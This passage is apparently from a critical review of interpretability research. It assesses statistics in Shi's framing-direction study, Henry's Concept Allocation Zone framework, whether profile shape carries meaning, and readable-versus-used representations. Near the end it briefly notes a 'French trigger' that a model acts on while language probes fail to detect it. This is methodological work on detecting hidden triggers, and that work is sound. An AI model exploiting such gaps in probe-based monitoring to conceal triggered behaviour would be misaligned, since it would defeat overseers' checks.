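Shi does not explain how the t value was calculated. One possible mistake is dividing the distance by the standard error of the random mean, although that would give −14.6. That would test whether the average random pair differs from 0.719, and the p-value would keep shrinking with more random pairs, even if the observed pair stayed at the 8th percentile.

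The two directions depend less on order than most random pairs do, but about one random pair in 12 did at least as well, so this is weak evidence of independence. A measure that accounts for the size of the effects might support Shi more strongly, because larger effects might produce larger differences between the two orders, and the framing direction changed answers about 2.3 times as much as random directions in a separate test.

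Shi also argues that the framing direction is robust to the choice of layer, because projections onto it correlate with the labels at above 0.85 in nearly all layers of two models. At layer 10 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Shi calculated this correlation on the same 720 examples used to train the direction. If the correlations at other layers also use training examples, their high values are poor evidence of robustness, as they would be for any vector tested on the examples used to build it.

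The separation also holds on separate test questions, where a probe at layer 10 was 100% accurate, but two classifiers that used only word counts were also 100% accurate. On 32 questions with new wording, the probe got 19 right (59.4%), while a simple keyword detector got 24 right. If the two framings are equally common, guessing would get at least 19 right about 19% of the time.

On these questions, the probe beat the stronger word-count classifier, which was 50% accurate, by 9.4 percentage points, or three questions. Shi reports this lead as 15.6 points, but that is the lead over the weaker classifier, which was 43.8% accurate. Shi does limit the main conclusion to sensitivity to question style and makes no claim that the models have internalised a form of moral reasoning.

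### Concept Allocation Zones

Henry's Concept Allocation Zone framework is meant to describe how concepts form with depth. Henry calculates the separation score from the section on random directions, ‖δ‖/√(tr Σ), at each layer and looks for peaks across layers. The low points between peaks mark the zone boundaries. The second version of the paper, from August 2026, reports an average of 2.20 zones per concept in each model, across 35 models and seven concepts. The first version reported 3.4.

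Shifting all activations by the same amount or scaling them all equally does not change this measure. With 250 texts per group and meaningless labels, it would be about √(2/250), or 0.09, at every layer. Its peak of 1.17 for credibility in GPT-2-XL is far higher, so the separation is not due to chance in sampling.

The evidence for individual zones is weaker. The method divides the whole network into one or more zones, so finding a zone is not evidence that a concept forms there. It also accepts peaks that rise above their surroundings by as little as 0.5% of the profile's maximum, which is about 0.006 for the credibility profile. The sampling error of the measure at one layer is larger, roughly 0.013 if the activations have 50 effective dimensions. Errors at neighbouring layers are correlated, which makes false peaks less likely, but only a null baseline for the whole profile can show how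 often they occur.

A change in unrelated variation can also split one zone into two. Suppose the group averages are 10 units apart at three successive depths, while the total variance within the groups is 100, 200 and 100. The separation is then 1, 0.71 and 1. The profile has two peaks even though the distance between the groups never changed. A few unusually variable coordinates at the middle depth could cause this. Henry acknowledges that a classifier could distinguish the groups better at one layer than at another with the same separation value.

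Henry uses several baselines:

- For concepts with more than one peak, the directions at the shallow and deep peaks have average cosines of 0.12 to 0.41, compared with a typical size of about 0.02 for random directions. This comparison has the usual weakness of an isotropic baseline.
- In a companion study, removing the concept direction at the weakest zones passed a 20-point threshold for reduced separation in 98% of cases, compared with 28% at layers far from any peak. The ratio between the two rates varies from about 1.7 with a 5-point threshold to about 20 with a 50-point threshold.
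- A permutation baseline for the weakest zones covers 5 of the 28 models in that study.
- A behavioral test compared removal at peak layers with removal at matched control layers. The difference was indistinguishable from chance.

The removal results are partly circular, as Henry points out. The method selects peaks where the group averages are far apart, then removes the direction that separates those averages and measures how much separation remains. Only the effect that reaches the final layer is informative. The behavioral comparison avoids this circularity, and it does not support the idea that peak layers are special.

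Henry also predicted, based partly on the BERT pipeline, that concepts would appear in a consistent order across models. The first version reported a median rank correlation of 0.473 between each model's order and the average order. In the second version, the median fell to 0.05, and the correlation was positive in 17 of 29 models (p = 0.54). Defining a concept's depth by its tallest peak instead of its highest-scoring zone raises the median to 0.43. The companion study, which used the tallest-peak definition with 17 concepts, found 0.404. Concepts may tend moderately towards a common order, but the result depends heavily on how the researcher chooses one depth for a concept with several peaks.

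None of Henry's seven predictions is confirmed in the second version. Henry presents the framework mainly as a way to measure and describe layer profiles, which is easier to defend than the claim that each zone is where the model assembles a concept.

### Whether the shape of a profile is enough

A researcher might accept that the height of a profile has no natural meaning but argue that its shape still does. A simple model shows how far this defence works. Suppose the score at a layer is

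s = a + b × x

Here x is the amount of the concept, a is an offset common to all texts at that layer, and b is the layer's scale. For two conditions at the same layer, the difference is

s₁ − s₀ = b × (x₁ − x₀)

The offset cancels, but the scale remains. In the table's example, x = 0 in the concept-free condition, and the standard deviation of x is 1 at every layer.

| Layer | Offset a | Scale b | True difference in x | Score without concept | Score with concept | Difference in score | d′ |
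|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 16 | 6 | 2 |
| 25 | 40 | 12 | 1 | 40 | 52 | 12 | 1 |

The difference in score grows sixfold between layers 5 and 25, although the true difference in x halves. The order of the conditions at each layer is reliable, but the slope and peak across layers are not, as the owl-preference profile showed.

The defence works for claims that compare conditions at one layer. For example, in the experiment that asked models to think about a word, the gap between "think" and "don't think" at a given layer is the same whether or not zero is the right baseline. But a claim that the representation fades towards the last layer does depend on zero being the right baseline.

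Dividing by the spread recovers the correct pattern in the table because the signal and the spread have the same scale. It can still mislead if only the spread changes. If variation in punctuation doubled the standard deviation of the scores at layer 15, d′ would fall from 2 to 1 with no change in the concept. d′ therefore measures how well the scores separate the groups at each layer, not how much of the concept is present.

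### Readable, computed and used

Even a correctly measured peak shows only where a concept is easy to read. The information may come from a much earlier layer or from the token embeddings, and later layers may ignore the direction the researcher reads. Tenney and colleagues similarly caution that finding a pattern with a probe does not reveal how the model uses it.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) directly tests whether BERT uses a property by removing information about it from one layer and measuring how well the model still predicts words. When the words were visible in the input, a standard probe could identify parts of speech with more than 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing this information hurt predictions most at layer 11. When the word to be predicted was hidden, removal hurt most around layer 3 and at layer 12. The layers that mattered most therefore depended on whether the word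 was visible, which a single layer-by-layer profile cannot show.

Removal is also biased towards late layers. If information is removed at layer 3 of a 12-layer network, the nine later layers could rebuild it from other parts of the activation, but after removal at layer 11 only one layer is left to do so. The large effect at layer 11 may therefore overstate how much more the model relies on the information there.

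Shi's results also show a difference between how well a direction can be read at a layer and how much it affects the model there. The framing direction separated the two kinds of question best at layer 10 and much less well by layer 15, where the squared gap between the groups was smaller than the sum of their variances. Yet adding the layer-10 direction at layer 15 changed the difference between the model's answers to the two kinds of question by 2.16, compared with 2.00 at layer 10. These sizes are uncertain because another table gives an effect with the opposite sign for what appears to be the same intervention at layer 10. Although the probe was perfectly accurate at layer 10, removing the directions there had almost no selective effect, so the model did not depend on them at that layer.

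The French trigger is the opposite case, in which the model uses a signal that the language probes cannot detect. Corrupting the final position removed the French output even at layers where the probes classified the prompt as English, so a low score on a French direction would have been poor evidence that the trigger was inactive.

To find where a network computes a concept, a researcher can fix one concept vector v and measure u · v at each layer, where u is the update that layer adds to the residual stream. The same measurement on control prompts shows how much the layer adds along v when the concept is absent. To test whether the network uses the concept, the researcher has to change the activation along v and measure the effect on the output. The baseline for this test is the effect of equally large changes along unrelated concept vectors at the same layer.
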